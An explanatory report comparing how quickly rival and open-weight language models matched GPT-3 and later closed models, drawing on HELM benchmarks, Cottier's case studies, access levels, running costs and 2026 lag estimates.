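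Size still mattered. No model with fewer than 50 billion parameters won more than 55% of its comparisons, and larger models seemed to recall more facts. Megatron-Turing NLG, which is ten times the size of Anthropic's model, had similar accuracy on most scenarios, but it answered 38.5% of factual questions correctly from memory on Natural Questions, against 28.7% for Anthropic's model. On WikiFact, another test of factual recall, it led by 34.3% to 22.3%.

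The cutoff of 50 billion parameters is weak evidence about the effect of size. Liang and colleagues thought the jump in accuracy there might be due less to size than to Anthropic's further training of its model on instructions and on people's judgments of its answers. They also doubted that their prompts suited small models, which may do better after fine-tuning.

Training compute might predict accuracy better, but too few developers had published the figures for the team to check. BLOOM suggests that compute would be an imperfect predictor too. Epoch AI lists BLOOM's training compute as 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth more than GPT-3's, but BLOOM ranked lower.

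Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, later tested the role of compute on models with published figures. They collected benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and combined them into a few summary measures. The main one, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the differences between models. Within each family, it rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

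S = θ × log C + ν

S is the summary score and C is the training compute. The slope θ and the starting level ν differ between families, and together they describe how efficiently a developer turns compute into capability. Suppose two families gain one point for every tenfold increase in compute, but one starts half a point higher. The other family needs 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as much compute to reach the same score. Compute is therefore a good guide to how one developer's models rank, but it can be misleading when comparing two developers with different data and methods.

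HELM also shows that models that predict text well do not always do tasks well. Five models were consistently best at predicting English text, including OPT-175B, BLOOM and GPT-J, which has only 6 billion parameters, but GPT-J was not among the ten most accurate on tasks. The comparison is imperfect because some developers had trained their models on the Pile, one of the text collections used in the test. Still, it is a reason not to treat Jurassic-1's clear lead over GPT-3 in AI21's text-prediction tests as strong evidence that it was better at tasks.

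### GPT-3 was no longer OpenAI's best model

By the time of these tests, OpenAI had replaced GPT-3 as its best model. Its text-davinci-002, which it had trained further to follow instructions, won more than 90% of its comparisons. On several of HELM's additional tests, the gap to the next developer's best model was far larger than the few points that usually separated GPT-3 from its rivals:

| Test | text-davinci-002 (%) | Best model from another developer (%) |
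|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 62.0 | 36.2 (Anthropic-LM) |
| BBQ (questions designed to reveal social stereotypes) | 89.5 | 48.4 (T0++, from BigScience) |
| Reasoning puzzles in plain English | 65.1 | 29.4 (OPT-175B) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 35.0 | 16 or less |

OpenAI's model for writing code, code-davinci-002, did even better on the last two, with 72.7% and 52.1%. Epoch AI dates that model to 15 March 2022, seven weeks before Meta released OPT-175B. By the time Meta roughly matched the GPT-3 of 2020, OpenAI therefore already had a much stronger generation of models. The API charges for HELM work out at two cents per thousand tokens for both GPT-3 and the newer text-davinci-002.

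Liang and colleagues attributed much of text-davinci-002's lead to instruction training, since Anthropic's model, the only other large one trained this way, also did well for its size. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because OpenAI had not published text-davinci-002's size or training data.

The measured lag depends more on which model is the reference than on any detail of the tests. By late 2022, several developers had caught up with GPT-3, but none of those in HELM had caught up with OpenAI's best available model.

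### What HELM leaves uncertain

Several models that might have ranked high are missing because the Stanford team had no access to them: Google's PaLM and LaMDA, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Megatron-Turing NLG and Anthropic's model were also closed, but their owners gave the team access, so a ranking like this depends partly on which companies cooperate.

The team also could not check most of the training data, so some models may have seen the test questions. Using the same prompt for every model does not remove the effect of prompting either, because models may respond to it differently. On one question-answering test, a change of wording gave Anthropic's model a score of 67.3% but cut BLOOM's from around 60% to 8.5%. Liang and colleagues found no format that was best for every model.

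How testers ask multiple-choice questions can matter even more. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage, OPT-175B scored 79.1% when the team measured the probability of each answer separately. When they divided each probability by the answer's probability without the passage, as OpenAI did on some tests, it scored 54.8%. When they listed all the answers together, as on a school exam, it scored 30.2%, little better than guessing. That 49-point range is about three times Gopher's 16-point lead over GPT-3 on MMLU.

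GPT-3 was also one of the least stable models in the study. For 24 of the 28 models, changing the five examples typically moved the score by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions were GPT-3, two of its smaller versions and YaLM. On a test of answering questions from a given passage, GPT-3 scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with three different sets of examples, so a model scoring 0.5 could have ranked above or below it depending on the set used.

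### Turning scores into months

HELM ranks models at one point in time. Measuring how many months behind a rival is also requires a dated record of the best scores. Several groups now maintain such records, mostly to compare open-weight models with closed ones.

Raschka used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on the same scale. The calculation for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model at the time, goes as follows:

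1. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337.
2. The first publicly available closed model to score at least 337 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026.
3. Kimi's developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, published the weights on 4 November, 64 days later. That is the lag at release.
4. By 3 December, no open-weight model had scored higher, so the lag had grown by a day each day, to 93 days.

The best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which put Kimi 31 points behind. This doesn't affect the calculation, because a new closed record widens the gap in points but doesn't change the date on which an earlier model reached 337.

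The record also rises in steps, so a small difference in score can make a large difference in time. Every score above the previous record, up to Claude Fable 5.1's score, gets the same date, 1 September. A model that scored one point more than Fable 5.1 would get the date of the next record, which could be weeks later.

The same method gives a rough lag for the GPT-3 era. If OPT-175B counts as matching GPT-3, it came out 704 days after OpenAI's paper. Raschka's lags for major open-weight releases since 2024 are mostly between two and six months, including 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek's R1. The comparison is only suggestive, because Raschka counts from the day a closed model becomes publicly available, not from a paper, and because GPT-3's leading successors were also closed.

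### Deciding when a model has caught up

Epoch AI's average of four months for 2026 depends on a more lenient definition of catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

To judge significance, they used bootstrapping. They drew random samples from their benchmark scores, with some scores repeated and others left out, and recalculated the index for each sample. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the samples. Under the stricter requirement that its actual index score be higher, the average lag was six months.

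The average gap over the same period was eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and about seven points for January 2023 to October 2025.

These figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models, nearly twice as far behind as Moonshot's.

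### Why the estimates differ

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares the best public models from China and the United States. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best US models. Each 200 points on CAISI's scale triples the odds of solving a given task. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 200 points higher has odds of three to one, or 75%, and one 400 points higher has odds of nine to one, or 90%.

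*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks lags on an Artificial Analysis index, gives a lag of 2.2 months for the same DeepSeek model. The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. In *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models were eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions and four to six months behind on public ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks, in which case public scores would understate the gap.

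The lag also varies by skill. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release on the general index that Raschka used. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the American and British government testing institutes examined its ability to attack computer systems, including by turning a known vulnerability into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models.

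The six-to-seven-month lag that Barry found in cyber security comes from a lookup similar to Raschka's. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). They caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

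| Source | Model or group that is behind | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January–May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five domains | About 8 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General capability | 2.2 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber security | 6–7 months |
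| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | General capability | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | General capability | 177 days |

### Single tries and repeated tries

Two models with the same score can differ in consistency. Suppose one model always solves the same 60% of the questions, and another has a 60% chance of solving any question on each try. Both score about 60% on a single try. If a question counts only when the model gets it right three times in a row, the first still scores 60% but the second scores about 22%.

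HELM's robustness scores similarly count a model's worst result across slightly altered versions of each question, such as versions with typing errors. On questions about stories, Megatron-Turing NLG scored 72.6% on the original text but 38.9% on this measure. If the rival is less consistent than the leader, a lag calculated from single-try scores could therefore be too short for someone who needs a model to work every time.

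### Lags from growth rates

A lag can also be calculated from a growth rate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research group that measures how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks AI models can complete. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and the length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, growing by a factor of 1.74 takes about 0.8 doublings, or 4.4 months.

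Task length for open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. Such projections are fragile because a single release can change the lag abruptly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek's V3 9.8 months behind in December 2024. Raschka, using a different index, puts DeepSeek's R1 a little over four months behind in January 2025.

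In mid-2026 the AI company Doubleword drew a straight line through the lags since 2024 and extended it to zero, which it reached on the date in the title of Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026). On the same date, Raschka, using another Artificial Analysis index, found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

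## Who could use the models, and when

HELM left out Gopher and several other models because the Stanford team couldn't access them. Ordinary developers and researchers were even less likely to get special access. For them, a rival caught up with GPT-3 only when they could first use it, often long after its announcement.

### Degrees of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, proposed six levels of access to an AI system, from fully closed to fully open. Five degrees are enough to describe GPT-3 and its rivals:

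| Degree of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Read about the model | Gopher |
| By invitation | Send text to the model, if the developer approves the applicant | GPT-3 until November 2021 |
| Open API | Sign up and send text to the model, within the developer's limits | Jurassic-1 Jumbo |
| Weights on request | Run, study and alter the model, if the developer approves the applicant | OPT-175B |
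| Weights free to download | Run, study and alter the model without asking | BLOOM |

Solaiman counts all downloads as one level. The table separates the last two degrees because Meta chose who received OPT-175B's weights, while BigScience let anyone download BLOOM's. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reserves the term *fully open* for models whose developers publish the training data, source code and all documentation as well as the weights.

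The largest difference in access is between using a model through an API and having its weights. An API customer can build a product without owning any AI chips, but depends on the model's owner for the price, the rules and the model itself. *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy* notes that OpenAI monitored and reviewed what its customers built and limited how fast they could generate text. A customer also can't look inside the model to see why it makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues gave this as a reason for building OPT, arguing that restricted access was holding back work on bias, abusive output and reliability.

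For a model's owner, the main difference between offering an API and publishing the weights is control. OpenAI could close a customer's account, but a developer can't take back weights it has published.

### GPT-3's own opening

OpenAI opened its API as a private beta on 11 June 2020, two weeks after the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI (2020) said it was selling access instead of publishing the weights because the income would help pay for its research, the models were too large and expensive for most organizations to run, and an API would make it easier to respond to misuse.

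Anyone could apply for access, but OpenAI decided who received it. Early users included the search company Algolia, the study-aid company Quizlet and the discussion site Reddit. OpenAI (2020) reported that the API had drawn tens of thousands of applications by September 2020. OpenAI also had tens of thousands of applicants for a separate academic program, but had admitted very few researchers.

Developers with access needed a second approval before they could offer an application to the public. OpenAI asked who would use the application, how they might misuse it and how open-ended it was. OpenAI was most wary of applications that would let people easily generate large amounts of text on any subject.

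Microsoft got a better deal. In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to it for use in its own products.

OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (March 2021) reported more than 300 applications, tens of thousands of developers, and an API output of 4.5 billion words a day. Many people were therefore using GPT-3 indirectly. Someone searching a news archive through Algolia's product, for example, could benefit from the model but couldn't give it a task of their own.

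On 3 November 2021 Microsoft added GPT-3 to Azure, its cloud computing service, by invitation only, and limited the first customers to well-defined uses (Microsoft, 2021). *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models* described GPT-3 as publicly available since the previous year, although OpenAI still had a waiting list.

OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021, nearly 18 months after the paper (OpenAI, 2021). Developers in supported countries could then sign up and start at once. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) named Cuba, Iran and Russia among the countries still excluded. OpenAI still reviewed applications before they went live and banned adult content and text for political campaigns.

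Six of the eight larger models announced in 2021 came out before that date, so their developers were claiming to have passed a model that most programmers had never been able to try. In April 2021 Zeng and colleagues mentioned GPT-3's limited access and mainly English training text when explaining why they had built PanGu-α.

### Jurassic-1 and the first open API

On 11 August 2021 AI21 Labs opened Jurassic-1 Jumbo to anyone who signed up, 14 months after GPT-3's private beta began and three months before OpenAI dropped its waiting list. Jurassic-1 was the first model of GPT-3's size that developers without OpenAI's approval could use.

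Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, thought the API was the most important thing about Jurassic-1. In his view, HyperCLOVA and PanGu-α had already matched or exceeded GPT-3 but "came and went" because the public couldn't use them in any meaningful way. He compared Jurassic-1 to GPT-J, a small free model that, by his account, people shut out of OpenAI's API were using heavily even though it was much weaker than GPT-3.

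Users of the open API had to give AI21 an email address and a phone number, and AI21 capped the amount of text they could generate, partly to prevent misuse. Companies that wanted to serve many customers had to apply for a custom model, and AI21 reviewed each application by hand. In September 2021 VentureBeat reported a free allowance of 10,000 tokens a day for the largest model, with no published price for buying more.

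The free allowance of 10,000 tokens a day was enough to try Jurassic-1 but not to test it properly. The ten tests on which AI21 compared it with GPT-3 contain about 27,000 questions. At 100 tokens per question, running them all once would take 2.7 million tokens, or 270 days of the free allowance. Abhishek Iyer, who wrote the VentureBeat article, contacted AI21 and got a larger quota. He tested Jurassic-1 on 157 quiz questions, and it did worse than GPT-3, though GPT-3 had the benefit of an example prompt supplied by OpenAI.

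### HyperCLOVA, Yuan 1.0 and the models that stayed inside

Naver put HyperCLOVA into its own products first. Naver executive Nako Sung told VentureBeat that the company started by using the model to correct typing errors in search queries. Naver then used it to condense shopping reviews into one line, write marketing phrases and hold conversations with elderly people who live alone.

Outsiders had to wait longer to write their own prompts. Naver began testing HyperCLOVA Studio with its own staff on 20 July 2021 (Kang, *For Everyone to Use... Naver's 'No Code AI' Experiment*). The studio lets people who can't program give the model a task by typing a description and some examples. Naver opened it to customers as a closed beta, renamed CLOVA Studio, in February 2022 (Naver, 2023). About 100 startups had joined by August 2022 (Choi, *"Let's Speed Up Commercialization"...Nakao Lowers the Threshold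 for Supergiant AI*). By October 2023 more than a thousand companies and institutions were using it.

A customer's use of the studio doesn't prove that the 204-billion-parameter model worked as well as GPT-3. The customer may not even have used that model, because the studio offered several versions of HyperCLOVA.

Inspur offered an API for Yuan 1.0 to people who applied through its website. Wu and colleagues also promised access to a terabyte of their training text, which OpenAI had not offered for GPT-3.

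DeepMind did not give outsiders access to Gopher. Microsoft and NVIDIA also restricted Megatron-Turing NLG, although they later let the Stanford team test it for HELM. Microsoft announced that model on 11 October 2021. Three weeks later it invited Azure customers to buy access to OpenAI's GPT-3 rather than Megatron-Turing NLG, which was larger and probably slightly better.

### What happened to PanGu-α's weights

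In their April 2021 paper, Zeng and colleagues said they were looking for a proper way to give research institutes and companies access to PanGu-α, either by publishing the models or through an API.

OpenI, the Chinese code-sharing site that hosts the project, lists files for the versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters, which anyone can download after registering. For the largest version, the list shows the Chinese for "coming soon" instead of a link. The list still showed this in or after January 2024, nearly three years after the announcement.

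Peng Cheng Laboratory led the joint team that built PanGu-α with Huawei and Peking University. The laboratory's *PanGu-α Introduction* has no link to the largest version of the model. The laboratory explained that the file was around a terabyte, that running the model was slow and laborious, and that the team was still testing it. It recommended 64 of Huawei's Ascend 910 processors for running the largest version and eight for the smaller ones. The project's Apache 2.0 license allows anyone to use and alter what the team publishes, but the team has not published the file for the largest version.

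Gao's (2020) slides, *The Open Source Ecosystem and Data Sharing Security System*, mark PanGu-α as open in all four categories compared (data, algorithm, model and service) and GPT-3 as open only in service. The slides must be later than their date, since they describe a model from 2021. The PanGu-α row covers both the 200-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions, so the tick for the model may apply only to the smaller one. The download lists are better evidence, and they suggest that the largest version was never released.

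### Downloadable weights

Until May 2022, no developer had made the weights of a GPT-3-like model widely available. Rethink Priorities, which uses that term for dense text models trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, counted nine such models between GPT-3 and OPT-175B.

Meta then published its smaller OPT models, up to 66 billion parameters, for anyone to download. It offered the 175-billion-parameter model on request to academic researchers, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories, but not to ordinary software companies. Ben Cottier, who wrote the Rethink Priorities case studies, estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get the full model. Meta also released the training code and the team's logbook, which recorded hardware failures and other problems.

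BLOOM followed in July 2022, with weights that anyone could download. Tsinghua University's GLM-130B came out in August. Cottier wrote in one place that anyone could download it and in another that users still needed approval. Both could be true if approval was a formality.

| Model | First use by outsiders | Terms | Months after the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | August 2021 | Open API with a daily cap | 14 |
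| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 or later | API by application | 16 or more |
| HyperCLOVA | February 2022 | Closed beta of a studio tool | 20–21 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2022 | Test access for the HELM team | 19 or more |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | Weights on request | 23 |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | Weights free to download | 25–26 |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | Weights, possibly subject to approval | 26–27 |
| Gopher | None | Internal only | – |
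| PanGu-α, largest version | None | Internal only | – |

BLOOM ranked below GPT-3 in HELM, so even 26 months may understate the wait for a free model as good as GPT-3. In November 2022 Cottier was 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 had weights that anyone could download immediately. He thought GLM-130B came closest.

The rivals that published their weights were offering something that GPT-3's users had never had.

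### What it cost to run one

Having the weights is only useful to someone who can run them. Cottier estimated the cost for several uses:

| Use | Computing cost | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million English words from one copy of BLOOM, running for 24 hours | $240 | One top computer science graduate with a relevant course, for three months |
| The same amount of text from GPT-3 through the API | $4,000 | Almost none |
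| Text equal to 1% of all tweets for a year, from copies of BLOOM | $160,000 (range $88,000–260,000) | Five software developers and five machine learning engineers |
| A GPT-3-sized coding assistant for a million programmers | $2 million (range $260,000–8.4 million) | 15 software developers and five machine learning engineers |

The $240 figure is reasonably consistent with the hardware required. Producing 150 million words in a day means about 2,300 tokens per second, if a token is three quarters of a word. At two operations per parameter, BLOOM needs 352 billion operations per token, or about 8 × 10^14 per second. Eight NVIDIA A100 chips could do that at a third of their peak speed, and they have enough memory if each has 80 gigabytes. Spread over eight chips, $240 a day is $1.25 per chip per hour. The estimate also assumes that the chips answer many requests at once all day.

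Most users would not keep them that busy. At the API's price of two cents per thousand tokens, $240 buys 12 million tokens, or about nine million words. Anyone who needed the model available all day but used fewer words than that would have paid less through the API and avoided three months of setup.

For heavy users, running their own copy of a model was about 17 times cheaper than using OpenAI's API. At Cottier's rate, 30 copies of BLOOM could have generated 4.5 billion words a day, the API's output in March 2021, for $7,200 a day. The comparison is rough because smaller models probably generated some of the API's output.

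Training a model cost far more than running one copy. Cottier put the computing cost of the final training run at $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Including trial runs and failed attempts raised the OPT-175B figure to about $6 million. He was 85% confident that in the two years after the GPT-3 paper, only technology companies with more than $10 million developed such models, sometimes with academic or state partners. He thought hundreds to thousands of people had the skills and money to run one independently. OpenAI was therefore right in 2020 that its models were hard for most organizations to run, but they were much harder to train.

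Cottier also estimated that even the largest worthwhile use of a GPT-3-like model would cost only about 20% as much as developing it. In February 2023 he concluded instead that the most commercially successful models take much more computing power to run than to develop. The cost of a single copy doesn't depend on the 20% estimate.

### Access as evidence

Access is easier to check than most other signs of catching up, because anyone can try to sign up for a model or download its weights. For example, PanGu-α's row on OpenI is empty. Downloadable weights also let outsiders run their own tests.

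A lack of access proves much less, because a developer may keep a model private for many reasons. DeepMind had Gopher by December 2020. Cottier estimated that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper about nine months sooner than it did, and thought the delay was partly meant to slow the spread of a powerful model. The largest version of PanGu-α stayed private too, but its developers had described it as under-trained and had not finished testing it. Both models were private, although Gopher was better than GPT-3 and the largest PanGu-α may not have been.

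Solaiman found that large companies tended to keep powerful systems closed, while organizations founded on principles of openness released theirs. Downloadable weights may therefore have come later only because the best-equipped developers didn't want to publish them. Cottier thought that Google and DeepMind were already well able to build GPT-3-like models and had lacked only the knowledge of how useful such models would be.

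*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators run a system of access tiers based on each user's purpose and safety. The date of a model's public release would then depend on the regulator as well as the developer.

### Releases and private models in 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Raschka's index on 3 December 2026. Moonshot had released it on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later, on 4 November. The 64-day lag is counted to the date the weights were published. Counted to the release date, it is 52 days. In the GPT-3 era, Huawei and Naver did not publish free weights for their largest models within two years of announcing them.

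The leading laboratories also hold stronger models than the ones they sell, as DeepMind did with Gopher. Measuring the lag between public releases leaves this out. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model five months before selling it, and a Chinese rival finishes its own two months before publishing the weights. If the rival's release comes three months after the American one, the public lag is three months, but the lag between the finished models is six months.

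## How the measures disagree, and which question each one answers

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months of OpenAI's paper, but more than two years passed before anyone could freely download a model of GPT-3's size. Ben Cottier's case studies for Rethink Priorities are the main attempt to interpret dates like these. He spent about 500 hours on the research and consulted about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He finished the study in December 2022 and added corrections in early 2023.

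### Cottier's definition

Cottier calls a model GPT-3-like if it meets four conditions:

1. It is dense.
2. Its developer trained it to predict the next token of a text.
3. Its training took at least 10^23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute.
4. It processed enough text to follow the scaling laws approximately.

He looked for such models up to 1 September 2022 and found 13, including GPT-3. The table covers 11 of the 12 rivals, leaving out DeepMind's Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher.

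| Model | Training finished (Cottier's estimate) | Announced | Cottier's verdict against GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2020 | December 2021 | Better |
| HyperCLOVA | May 2021 | May 2021 | Even odds of being at least as good |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | June 2021 | August 2021 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | July 2021 | October 2021 | Better |
| Yuan 1.0 | July 2021 | October 2021 | Probably similar, in Chinese |
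| LaMDA-PT (the Google model behind FLAN) | By September 2021 | September 2021 | Probably worse |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | September 2021 | December 2021 | Probably similar, in Chinese |
| PaLM (Google, 540 billion parameters) | November 2021 | April 2022 | Much better |
| OPT-175B | January 2022 | May 2022 | Similar |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | July 2022 | Similar |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | August 2022 | Probably better |

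Cottier was generally about 80% confident in his verdicts. He left PanGu-α off the list and was 90% confident that it was clearly weaker than GPT-3. He was only 50% confident that HyperCLOVA was at least as powerful as GPT-3.

### Where the definition strains

HyperCLOVA is on the list and PanGu-α is not because of a choice between disputed compute estimates. By the six-operations rule, both models reach 10^23 FLOP at a little over 80 billion training tokens. Estimates of the tokens actually used include about 40 billion for each model, but also 560 billion for HyperCLOVA and 258 billion for PanGu-α. Cottier used the higher estimate for HyperCLOVA, rounded down, and the lower one for PanGu-α.

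He had some reason to treat them differently, since Huawei's own chart seems to support the low figure for PanGu-α, while the low figure for HyperCLOVA has no named source. He had not had time to study Naver's paper, but HyperCLOVA probably belongs on the list, because the 300 billion tokens Naver used for its commercial versions would put it well over the threshold.

Cottier also judged the quality of several Asian models by their training compute. He had not assessed Yuan 1.0's abilities and inferred them from its compute. He did the same for ERNIE 3.0 Titan, though the compute figure in Baidu's paper may not describe Baidu's own run. His verdicts on these two models are therefore not independent evidence that compute predicts ability.

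The list of GPT-3-like models includes LaMDA-PT, although Cottier thought it was probably worse than GPT-3. Counting the models on the list therefore gives the number of comparable training runs, which is larger than the number of successful rivals.

Leaving out sparse models avoids misleading parameter counts such as Wu Dao 2.0's 1.75 trillion. The compute threshold alone would exclude most of these models, if compute is calculated using only the parameters that process each token. Huawei's later PanGu-Σ has more than a trillion parameters, but training it took only about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. A sparse model that used 10 billion parameters per token would need 1.7 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, more than five times as many as GPT-3 processed. If a developer trained one on that many tokens, it might well match GPT-3, but Cottier's definition would still exclude it.

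Cottier's condition about training text is loose because a model can meet either the 2020 scaling laws or DeepMind's 2022 revision. GPT-3 itself had too little text by the 2022 standard, with 1.7 tokens per parameter compared with Chinchilla's 20.

The threshold of 10^23 FLOP also goes out of date as training methods improve. With the 2022 recipe, a model predicted to equal GPT-3 needs 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the threshold. If better methods cut that by another 10%, an equally good model would not count as GPT-3-like.

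On the cover sheet of his database, Cottier instead requires compute "comparable to or greater than GPT-3" and warns that the data are incomplete. A third of GPT-3's compute is hard to call comparable, but the stricter wording would probably exclude few models. By the six-operations rule, Yuan 1.0 used 84% of GPT-3's compute and Jurassic-1 Jumbo used 102%.

### Did OPT-175B replicate GPT-3?

Cottier counted a model as a replication if it had the same design as the original, was trained from scratch, and scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. He chose the 2% threshold partly by intuition and called it somewhat arbitrary. He found that OPT-175B averaged about two percentage points below GPT-3 over 14 benchmarks, so it only just passed.

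Changing the prompt layout can move a score by up to about two points. On the six benchmarks that both OpenAI and AI21 measured, GPT-3's scores through the API are 1.6 points higher on average than the scores in OpenAI's paper, so GPT-3 would pass the two-point test against its own published results by only 0.4 points. If the test applied to each benchmark separately, GPT-3 would fail on BoolQ and RTE, where the two measurements differ by 15 and six points.

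Yang (2023), in *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?*, reached the opposite verdict on OPT-175B. Yang counted a model at least as large as GPT-3 as a failure if it did not match the results in the original GPT-3 paper, and judged that OPT-175B and BLOOM had both failed to some extent. Yang did not consider similar results on some tasks sufficient, because OpenAI had evaluated GPT-3 on a much wider range of tasks.

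Yang suspected the training text first. OpenAI used a classifier, a program that sorts good pages from bad, to filter its web text. Meta and BigScience did not. Meta's text also still contained many duplicates after cleaning, and BigScience's relied heavily on academic datasets, which made it less varied. The amounts differed too:

| Model | Tokens collected | Tokens processed in training |
|---|---|---|
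| GPT-3 | 500 billion | 300 billion |
| OPT-175B | 180 billion | 300 billion |
| BLOOM | 341 billion | 366 billion |

OPT-175B therefore went through its text about 1.7 times on average, while OpenAI had more text than it used.

Yang also blamed how the two teams handled unstable training runs. Meta changed settings partway through, including the size of each parameter update, and at one point switched to a simpler training method and back. It also stored numbers in a format that handles very large values poorly. BigScience used a better format but kept an extra processing step it had added to fix the instability of the older one. Other researchers had linked that step to worse zero-shot results.

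These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them on models of this size. Testing them would mean retraining OPT-175B with one thing changed, and Yang estimated that a single run would take two months on about a thousand chips. Still, OPT-175B and BLOOM used about as much compute as GPT-3 or more, so if Yang is right, the difference came from factors that compute doesn't measure.

Some of the disappointment with OPT-175B probably came from comparing it with newer models. By early 2023, people who used "GPT-3" were mostly using versions that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Cottier avoided this problem by comparing OPT-175B with GPT-3's 2020 scores on 14 benchmarks. But readers of his study told him that practitioners found OPT-175B much worse in use than its scores suggested. He replied that he would probably not class OPT-175B as a successful replication if he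 were starting again. In January 2023 he added a note to the study saying that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall.

On that view, catching up with GPT-3 took at least 23 months, the time between GPT-3 and OPT-175B. By Yang's standard, no public replication had succeeded by 12 February 2023, more than 32 months after OpenAI's paper.

### The lag under each measure

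All the lags below run from 28 May 2020, when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper.

| Event | Model | Date | Months | Why it came when it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First better model finished | Gopher | December 2020 | 7 | DeepMind had started scaling up its models before the GPT-3 paper. |
| First larger dense model announced | PanGu-α | April 2021 | About 11 | Huawei announced the size while the model's loss was still falling. |
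| First open API from a rival | Jurassic-1 Jumbo | August 2021 | 14 | AI21 wanted customers and opened the model about two months after finishing it. |
| First better model published | Megatron-Turing NLG, then Gopher | October and December 2021 | 16 and 18–19 | Microsoft and NVIDIA took about three months to publish, and DeepMind took a year. |
| First declared replication | OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 | Meta did not start the project until about 17 months after the paper. |
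| First weights free to download | BLOOM | July 2022 | 25–26 | BigScience needed French state agencies to pay about €3 million for the computing. |

The longest lag is more than three times as long as the shortest. The order of events is also strange, since a better model was finished four months before anyone announced a larger one.

The gap also depends on the starting date. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019 and needed about three months to test it and write the paper, so it could have published in January 2020, four months sooner than it did. By that estimate, about 14 months passed between the end of GPT-3's training and the end of Gopher's, twice the figure in the table. The 11-month gap between the two models mentioned earlier starts from January 2020.

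### How long secrecy protects a lead

Completion dates are the best measure for a company deciding whether to keep a model secret, because it needs to know when its rivals will have an equivalent, whether or not they announce it. In January 2021, no publicly announced dense model was larger than GPT-3, although DeepMind had finished Gopher the month before.

Completion dates usually become known only when the rival publishes, which is too late for the decision. Training compute is a useful substitute because it indicates how much a rival must spend. Image generators seem to have spread much faster than models like GPT-3, and Cottier thought cost was a main reason. Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, took about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute and used chips about six times as efficient, which together would have made its training about 36 times cheaper. A member of EleutherAI estimated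 the cost at $300,000 for Stable Diffusion and $5 million for GPT-3, a ratio of about 17.

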